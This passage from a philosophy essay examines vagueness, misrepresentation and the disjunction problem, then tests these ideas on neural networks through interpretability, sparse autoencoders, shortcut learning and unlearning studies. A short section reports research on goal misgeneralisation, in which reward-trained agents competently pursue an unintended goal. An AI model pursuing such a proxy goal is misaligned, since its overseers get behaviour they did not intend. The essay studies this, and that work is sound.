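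The peak doesn't determine how close a thing must be to it for the word to apply. Sometimes a rough resemblance is enough. A hunter who calls the hybrid a mallard will still get the expected dinner, while a breeder who makes the same mistake may ruin a line of pure mallards. Past successful uses of the word therefore lie at many distances from the peak. Millikan, as quoted by Bergman, writes that these uses have "certain statistical properties but no definite cut-off point".

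The statistics don't supply a boundary. In an invented example, calling a bird a mallard has worked out well 99% of the time for pure mallards, 90% for birds with three-quarters mallard ancestry and 60% for first-generation hybrids. The word becomes less useful as mallard ancestry decreases, but these figures don't determine how useful it must be to count as correct.

Millikan's account is about words, but we can apply it to the mallard detector by asking which peak explains the detector's past success. It explains well why the hybrid is a borderline case. It also places decoys far from the peak, since they share little with mallards except their looks. It is less helpful with the teal, because mallards form one peak within the larger cluster of ducks, and either the peak or the cluster could explain the past success of a learner that has met only mallards.

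Millikan also describes equivocal concepts, which differ from both vague concepts and concepts whose content is a list. A "unicept" is one person's store of information about a subject, and it refers to whatever the collected information is about. It is equivocal if it mistakenly merges information about several things, as thoughts about "weight" did before people distinguished weight from mass. A mallard learner might learn from ducks that these things are edible and from decoys that they never fly away. If it kept both facts in one store, it would expect decoys to be edible and ducks to stay put. A learner with the concept "duck or decoy" could avoid both mistakes by knowing that the two kinds differ. Still, to call the merger a mistake, we need some reason to think that the store should have been about only one of them.

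### Why vagueness is probably a different phenomenon

Bergman first used vagueness as an example of harmless indeterminacy, but concludes in the later paper that the two are probably different. If they were the same, "my mother is tall" should have a range of exact contents, such as "my mother is at least 180.0 cm tall" and "my mother is at least 180.1 cm tall".

This resembles supervaluationism and has the same weakness, because the range needs a first and a last member. Bergman shows that we can't blur the ends by saying that the sentence has more than one range of contents. If a sentence met the conditions for having the contents P and Q, and also the conditions for having Q and R, it would meet the conditions for having P, Q and R. It would then have one longer range with ends as sharp as before.

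Millikan's explanation doesn't have this problem. A state with indeterminate content, in Bergman's sense, clearly meets the conditions for several contents. But according to Millikan, it is unclear for each exact height whether "tall" meets the condition for meaning "at least that tall". The condition is that people of that height are usefully close to the peak, and "usefully close" is vague. Bergman recognises that explaining vagueness in vague terms may seem circular, but suspects that a precise explanation would misdescribe it. Schiffer, in *Expression-Meaning and Vagueness*, is more pessimistic and argues that no existing theory of what gives expressions their meanings could accommodate vague expressions.

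We can separate vagueness from indeterminacy more simply, without relying on Millikan's theory. Martínez observes that the frog's state would remain indeterminate even if we replaced every vague term with a precise one. The same is true of the mallard detector. If we stipulate that a mallard is a bird with at least 80% mallard ancestry, and define "duck" just as exactly, the hybrid is no longer a borderline case, but we still don't know whether the detector represents mallards or ducks.

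Vagueness and indeterminacy can also occur together. In Stich's butterfly example, there is no clear point at which a bird's internal state starts to indicate "monarch or viceroy" instead of "monarch". Even if the words "monarch" and "viceroy" are perfectly precise, it is vague which content the state has. Bergman's definition of indeterminacy doesn't cover such cases, because it requires a state to clearly meet the conditions for several contents.

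### How learning can leave a boundary vague

Millikan's account explains why past success doesn't set an exact boundary, but a learner might still have settled on one. In *The Evolution of Vagueness*, O'Connor (2013) uses a computer model to show how learning could prevent this.

The model is a signalling game, which David Lewis introduced in 1969 to study how words could acquire meanings. A sender sees the state of the world and chooses a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. In O'Connor's version, the states form a line, like shades of colour or numbers of grains in a heap, and there are fewer signals than states. Each state has a best act, and both players earn more the closer the receiver's act is to it. For example, someone who asks for a blue crayon would rather get a greenish one than a yellow one.

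The players learn by trial and error. For each state, the sender has an urn that starts with one ball for each signal, and draws a ball at random to decide which signal to send. The receiver has a similar urn for each signal, with a ball for each act. After each round, both players add balls for the choices they made, in proportion to the payoff, which makes those choices more likely in later rounds.

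In one example there are ten states and two signals, and a perfect match earns 5. The state is 5, and the sender happens to choose signal 1 and the receiver act 6. Act 6 is one step from the best act, so they earn 4.61. The sender adds 4.61 balls for signal 1 to the urn for state 5, which makes the probability of sending signal 1 in that state 5.61/6.61, or 0.85.

O'Connor compares this with a learner that generalises. That learner also adds balls to the urns for nearby states, 2.79 for the nearest and 0.62 for the next.

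| State | Probability of signal 1 without generalising | Probability of signal 1 with generalising |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 3 or 7 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

After a million rounds, both kinds of learner usually divide the line into regions with a signal for each. The boundaries between regions are fairly sharp when the learners don't generalise. When they do, there are wide stretches where the sender sometimes uses one signal and sometimes the other. O'Connor measures the vagueness of a state as 1 minus the difference between the probabilities of its two most likely signals. A state scores 1 if the two signals are equally likely, and 0.1 if their probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The more widely the learners generalise, the higher the average score.

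The boundary can't become sharp because every success near it also strengthens the same signal on the other side.

The economist Barton Lipman showed that when two people want the same outcome, vague signals are never better than the best precise ones and are usually worse. This makes it puzzling that vague language exists. O'Connor explains vagueness as a side effect of learning quickly. In a game with 1,000 states and four signals, learners that generalised earned 89% of the best possible payoff after a million rounds, while those that didn't earned 41%. The advantage depends on how long they have to learn. With 200 states and 40 signals, the learners that generalised most did best after 100,000 rounds, but those that generalised little or not at all did best after ten million.

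Generalising to similar cases is also realistic. O'Connor cites a 1960 review that discussed 127 studies of it in people and other animals. But other limitations could also produce vague signals. For example, *Vagueness and imprecise imitation in signalling games* (Franke and Correia, 2016) explores what happens when individuals imitate one another imprecisely.

O'Connor discusses two objections to the model. The model doesn't reproduce higher-order vagueness, because each state has an exact probability for each signal. And because vagueness follows inevitably from the learning rule, a critic could say that O'Connor built it in. O'Connor answers that all models build in their results to some extent, and that this rule has independent support from psychology. The comparison of payoffs covers only two kinds of learning, and a more sophisticated learner might be both fast and precise.

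The model describes when the players use a signal, and a theory of content needs an extra premise to conclude that the signal's meaning is vague in the same places. The model also assumes that the payoff falls gradually with distance. This is reasonable for a line of birds running from pure mallards to pure pintails, and it could explain why a learner's responses to hybrids remain mixed. But if we arrange things by how they look, a convincing decoy is right beside a mallard and provides no meal. O'Connor's games don't include neighbours that differ so sharply in payoff, so we can't use them to determine whether responding to a decoy is an error.

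### Whether a vague property makes decoys errors

Vagueness might seem to solve the disjunction problem. On this proposal, the mallard detector represents one property with unclear boundaries, something like "roughly a duck". We then needn't list decoys separately in the detector's content to explain why they activate it, because they are just far from the property's centre.

Suppose first that the decoys fall in the unclear region. According to *Concepts Without Boundaries*, we may either apply a vague concept to a borderline case or decline to. A shop can put an orange-red paint on the shelf marked "red" or the one marked "yellow" without making a mistake. If decoys are borderline ducks, responding to them isn't a mistake either. These responses are correct on the list view and permissible on the new proposal, so on both views the detector has made no errors.

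The unclear region might include some of the decoys but not the crude ones. But the detector activated for only eight of the sixteen, probably the more convincing ones. If those eight are the ones in the unclear region, the detector ignored every decoy for which activating would have been an error.

If we count responses to borderline cases as partly wrong, the decoy that deceives the learner most completely can involve no error. Suppose a thing counts as a duck to the extent that it looks like a typical one. Responding to a crude decoy as a duck might then be 80% wrong, responding to a good one 20% wrong, and responding to a perfect one not wrong at all.

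Now suppose that the decoys fall clearly outside the concept, so the responses to them are errors. A good decoy looks very like a typical duck, so a property other than looks must exclude it, such as sharing the ancestry of ducks. The blurriness of the concept's edge can't explain the exclusion. Ancestry is vague too, because ducks evolved gradually from birds that were not ducks, but a decoy has no ancestors, so it would be excluded even if biologists agreed on an exact generation in which ducks began.

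Something else must make that property the right one, such as the detector's past successes, the kinds of things that exist or, as Buckner proposes, the direction of later corrections.

Decoys differ from borderline ducks. A learner that picks up a decoy and finds that it is plastic no longer doubts whether it is a duck, whereas examining the hybrid more closely doesn't resolve the doubt. If the detector's content is "mallard", vagueness can excuse at most its three responses to hybrids. The other 17 responses, to nine ducks of other species and eight decoys, are still errors.

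## Artificial neural networks as a test case

Researchers can retrain an artificial neural network to find out which part of its training gave a detector its content, but they can't rerun an animal's past. A network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, a program compares the network's output with a target, calculates the error and slightly adjusts the connections to reduce it. Researchers can keep every training example, read the activity of every unit, and train two copies on data that differ in a single respect. If the mallard learner were a network, we could train a second copy on the same mallards plus ten teal.

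Even a complete record of causes and responses doesn't settle whether a system has made an error. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who puts on glasses that flip the image and reaches left for an object on the right. Their visual system seems to have misrepresented where the object is, even though it carries as much information about the object as before.

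### A horse or a cow at night

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the internal states of networks represent, and some have debated a case that goes back to Fodor. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs when a network processes a picture of a horse, and also when it processes a picture of a cow at night. The pattern could be a "horse or cow at night" detector that is working properly, or a horse detector that has made a mistake. This matters in practice because researchers often look for a pattern that occurs when, and only when, horses are present, and a horse detector that makes mistakes would fail that test.

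In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) raise the same problem for studies that compare networks. Large networks with different designs and training data tend to organise their inputs in similar ways, and some researchers conclude that the networks are converging on the structure of reality. But if two networks both group cows seen at night with horses, their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

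One side of the debate appeals to what training optimised the pattern for, much as teleosemantic theories appeal to natural selection. If training produced the pattern because responding to horses reduced the network's errors, the pattern's function is to signal horses, and its response to the cow is a mistake.

There are two objections to this. The first is that if the training data included no cows at night, training never penalised responses to them. Dretske's account faced the same difficulty with shrews. The second is that training reduces the error of the network's final output, not the error of each unit. Suppose one unit responds to horses, cows at night and submarines, while another responds to horses and the back legs of tarantulas. If the network outputs "horse" only when both are active, it will identify horses perfectly, although neither unit is a horse detector. Training may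 have optimised the two units together for horses without giving either one the function of detecting them.

A rival test uses the predictions that follow from the pattern. If the network predicts that better light is equally likely to reveal a horse or a cow, "horse or cow at night" describes the pattern well. If it confidently predicts a horse and the light reveals a cow, the network was wrong. We could try this on a network that removes noise from pictures. If the pattern occurs for a noisy picture of a cow and the network fills in a mane, comparing the result with the original picture will show the error. The test is less informative for a network that only outputs a label, because it makes no further predictions about the animal.

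Another suggestion is that the response was a mistake if future training would remove it, just as you stop taking such animals for horses after a friend points out the cow's horns. If future training would preserve the response, the pattern is a "horse or cow at night" detector. This resembles Buckner's forward-looking theory and has the same difficulty with identical learners in different surroundings. We can carry out the future training on a network, but the result may depend on which training we choose. Correctly labelled pictures of farms at night would probably remove the response, while more pictures of racehorses might preserve it.

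### Mixed features and mistaken ones

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to mentions of Socrates and to mentions of Los Angeles. Such units are common because networks represent more concepts than they have units, so concepts have to share units.

To separate the concepts, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activity of one layer of the original network. It describes that activity using a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder reconstructs the layer's activity as a constant plus f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where f₁ is how active feature 1 is, d₁ is the pattern it adds, and so on. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept.

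Researchers usually label the features automatically. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short label describing what they have in common. Another model then uses only this label to predict how active the feature will be on new passages, and the accuracy of its predictions determines the label's score.

The choice of new passages strongly affects the score. If the Socrates and Los Angeles feature activates for one word in 10,000, there is about a 99% chance that 100 randomly chosen words will mention neither. The label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score because the model correctly predicts that the feature will stay inactive every time. Zhang and Wang instead asked a model to rank three passages that activated a feature weakly, moderately and strongly, a test that random guessing passes one time in six. They tested over 28,000 features from more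 than 600 autoencoders. The quarter of features that contributed most to the total activity were slightly harder to describe. The model ranked all three passages correctly 61.8% of the time for these features, compared with 64.1% for the rest.

Human labels can be imprecise too. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled and found only 235 different labels. The experts gave 101 features the same label, "plural nouns". They also added notes to 70 features, and 39 of these notes contained hedges such as "mostly" or "sometimes".

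None of these methods can distinguish a mixed feature from a mistaken one. A feature that activates "mostly" for plural nouns might represent plural nouns and something else, or it might represent only plural nouns and sometimes be wrong. The automatic test is biased towards the first interpretation, because "horse or cow at night" predicts a detector's activity at least as well as "horse" does, even if the cows are errors. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns that scores can be too high when researchers test labels on random passages instead of near misses. Testing a horse detector on near misses such as donkeys would show more exactly what activates it, but still wouldn't show which activations are errors.

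It may help to look at what a feature does as well as what activates it, because features that activate for different words can have similar effects. In one language model, Zhang and Wang found a feature that activates for "the" and another that activates for possessive words such as "whose". The two were rarely active together. But when Zhang and Wang artificially added each feature's pattern where neither was active, the effects on the model's next-word predictions were almost the same. Their similarity was 0.943, where 1 means that the effects point in exactly the same direction.

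David Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of principle for assigning content to a state, one based on the information the state carries and the other on how the system uses it. If the horse pattern leads a network to draw a mane on a cow, that use supports the interpretation that the pattern means "horse". But if the network's task never requires it to treat horses and cows differently, its use of the pattern supports "horse or cow" just as well.

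### When two properties always occur together

In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues described a widespread problem they called "shortcut learning", in which a network relies on something that accompanied the right answer during training but isn't what its designers wanted it to detect. In 2022, two groups led by Lauro Langosco and Rohin Shah introduced the term "goal misgeneralisation" for a similar problem, in which an agent trained by reward remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal.

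Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, created a shortcut by selecting real chest X-rays so that every patient with an enlarged heart had been X-rayed from front to back, and every healthy patient from back to front. A network trained on these images was 97.9% accurate on new images that followed the same pattern. When they swapped the directions, accuracy fell to about 40%.

The labels were correct throughout, but they fitted "enlarged heart" and "front-to-back X-ray" equally well. The network probably responded to a mixture of cues, including some related to the heart, because it got some of the swapped images right and a perfect direction detector would have got them all wrong.

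Agents trained by reward also have to settle on one of several properties that always occur together. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then gave them a choice between two other objects. An agent trained on red crosses mostly went for crosses of any colour, while one trained on red diamonds mostly went for red objects of any shape. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in both cases, so the difference must have come from how readily the networks learned each property. Of all the shapes and colours, crosses had the strongest influence on the agents' choices, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

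A few exceptions in the training data may not be enough to prevent a shortcut. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse rewarded for finding cheese that was usually in the top left corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner misses at most 1% of the available reward, so training puts little pressure on it to change. With ordinary training, the mouse kept running to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of mazes. In a similar task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, exceptions in 1% of mazes were enough to prevent the shortcut.

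Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried choosing mazes by the agent's "regret", the difference between the best possible reward and the reward it gets. If the mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is elsewhere, so this method selects the mazes that reveal the problem. It trained the mouse to look for the cheese even when the cheese was outside the corner in only 1% of the starting pool of mazes. The number of examples mattered less than whether they distinguished reaching the cheese from reaching the corner.

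### Retraining on counterexamples

In these maze experiments, any exceptions were present from the start. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether counterexamples could remove a shortcut a network had already learned. They trained a network to classify small photographs, with a square marker added to the pictures of cars. They then added the marker to pictures of other things and measured how often this changed the network's answer.

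Next, they retrained the network on unmarked pictures of cars and marked pictures of other things, all correctly labelled. A control network received the same pictures without markers.

| Network | Answers changed by adding the marker |
|---|---|
| never trained with the marker | 1.2% |
| trained on marked cars | 33.5% |
| retrained on counterexamples | 10.1% |
| retrained on the same pictures without markers | 24.8% |

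The counterexamples removed about 72% of the marker's extra influence, and the network's accuracy on cars rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. The control also reduced the influence somewhat, perhaps because its unmarked cars showed that a car needn't have a marker. But the marker still changed the network's answers about eight times as often as in a network that had never learned the shortcut.

The content of the counterexamples mattered even more in a second experiment. A computer searched for the best region of a simulated landscape, and in all 19 runs it wrongly ranked one region above another. Adding up to ten observations from random places corrected none of the rankings. Adding one observation near the underrated region corrected 13 of them, and adding five there corrected all 19.

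The marker experiment measured the network's answers and not its internal features, so we can't tell whether retraining weakened the link between the marker and cars or left it in place and added exceptions. But the marker still influenced the answers, so the new training hadn't completely replaced the shortcut.

Other studies suggest that a learned shortcut often survives inside a network. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) showed that ordinary retraining can fail to stop a network from relying on a shortcut. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a small network trained on a task where the correct answer depends on whether two inputs differ, but a third input usually matches the answer. They proved that the network learns this shortcut first. If cases where the third input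 doesn't match are rare enough, the network gets nearly all of them wrong, even with enough data to have learned the true rule if there were no shortcut. Their early results suggest that when these exceptions are more common, the network eventually learns the true rule but keeps the shortcut, with separate groups of units for each.

A network can also carry information about the right property without using it. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) describes earlier work in which retraining only the last layer made a network more reliable on cases where the shortcut failed. The earlier layers must already have carried the information the last layer needed. In such cases, correction changes which internal states control the network's answers, without necessarily changing the content of any of them.

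"Unlearning" methods try to make a trained network behave as if it had never seen certain data. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (November 2026) directly compared the internal features of the resulting networks with those of networks trained from scratch without the data, including in a case where the data contained a colour shortcut. Networks could pass the usual tests of behaviour while their features remained quite different from those of the networks trained from scratch, and in some cases the old features persisted.

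These findings make it harder to say that correction either changes a detector's content or reveals what that content already was. The mallard learner might stop picking up decoys because it has learned a second detector, for plastic, that overrides the first. The original detector would still activate for decoys, and we would still have to decide whether those activations were errors.

### Philosophers' proposals for networks

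Landau and Keren favour a teleosemantic theory that doesn't depend on evolution. They draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that an internal state can also acquire a function through learning or design, if it helps a system keep succeeding at some task. To find that function in a network, we have to know which later parts use the state and what they do with it. This explains how a network without ancestors could represent anything, but it still has the problem of tasks at which "horse" and "horse or cow at night" would have been equally successful.

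*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests another approach. We can sometimes describe a network using a simpler causal model, such as one in which a single variable records whether two shapes are the same. If the network behaves like the model except that it treats one pair of different shapes as the same, it is natural to say it has misrepresented them. But a model whose variable means "the same, or this particular pair" would fit the network even better. We can count the exception as an error only if we prefer the simpler model to the one that fits perfectly, much as Roche and Sober prefer a straight line to a curve that passes through every point.

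In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) argue that we can't find a network's content by examining its internal workings, because content depends on the network's history and surroundings. In their invented example, a programmer labels past loan cases "high risk" or "low risk", and a program called SmartCredit learns from them to classify applicants. They propose that its output means "high risk" because training rewarded it for matching those labels.

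Suppose the programmer wrongly labels three safe borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. If content depends on what the cases with that label share, SmartCredit's content is "high risk or one of A, B and C". If it depends on what the programmer meant, the content is "high risk", but then the programmer's intentions raise the same problem as the teacher's intentions did for Dretske.

Cappelen and Dever think that even the formula for calculating errors could affect content. Suppose SmartCredit gives a high-risk borrower a 0.01 probability of being high risk. Lowering that probability to 0.001 would increase the penalty by less than 2% under the Brier score, which squares the errors, but by 50% under log-loss, which uses logarithms. Training with log-loss therefore does more to discourage extreme errors. If SmartCredit tends to make extreme errors about bitcoin speculators, the simplest property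 that fits its outputs might be "high risk" under one score and "bitcoin speculator or other high-risk person" under the other.

Cappelen and Dever choose between such contents by looking for the theory that would give the people interpreting the network the most knowledge. If a bank never lends to bitcoin speculators, it learns more about its other applicants by taking the output to mean "high risk". Two banks with different lending policies might therefore need to interpret identical copies of SmartCredit differently.

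### Whose mistake it is

The main objection to treating networks as a test case is that the standard of error may come from us. If a cat classifier labels a raccoon as a cat, we call this a mistake because we wanted it to find cats. Cappelen and Dever discuss a stop-sign detector that fails when someone sticks a few pieces of coloured tape on a sign. This is a misclassification only if the network was detecting stop signs. Otherwise, it was detecting some complicated visual property all along, and the tape helped to reveal that property.

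Cappelen and Dever accept that human interests help determine what a network's outputs mean. They imagine a cancer detector that keeps adjusting its categories after training. It might become better at finding cancer, discover a more useful medical category, or drift towards something of no medical interest. They suspect that whether its outputs are still about cancer may depend partly on how we decide to talk about such systems. This dependence on us may be acceptable for a tool, but a theory of how brain states get their content can't rely on an interpreter or a teacher.

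The objection is strongest for classifiers trained on human labels, since their error signal measures only disagreement with a person. A language model that learns by predicting the next word has a more independent standard, because the text determines whether a prediction was right. But this standard only compares predictions with the text, so a model that predicts "the Earth is flat" makes no error if those words appear next in the document.

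A network that predicts the next frame of a video is more like the mallard learner. Suppose it processes a dark shape in a field as it would a horse, and predicts a horse's head when the camera's light comes on. The prediction is wrong because the animal is a cow, even though people chose the videos and the formula for measuring errors.
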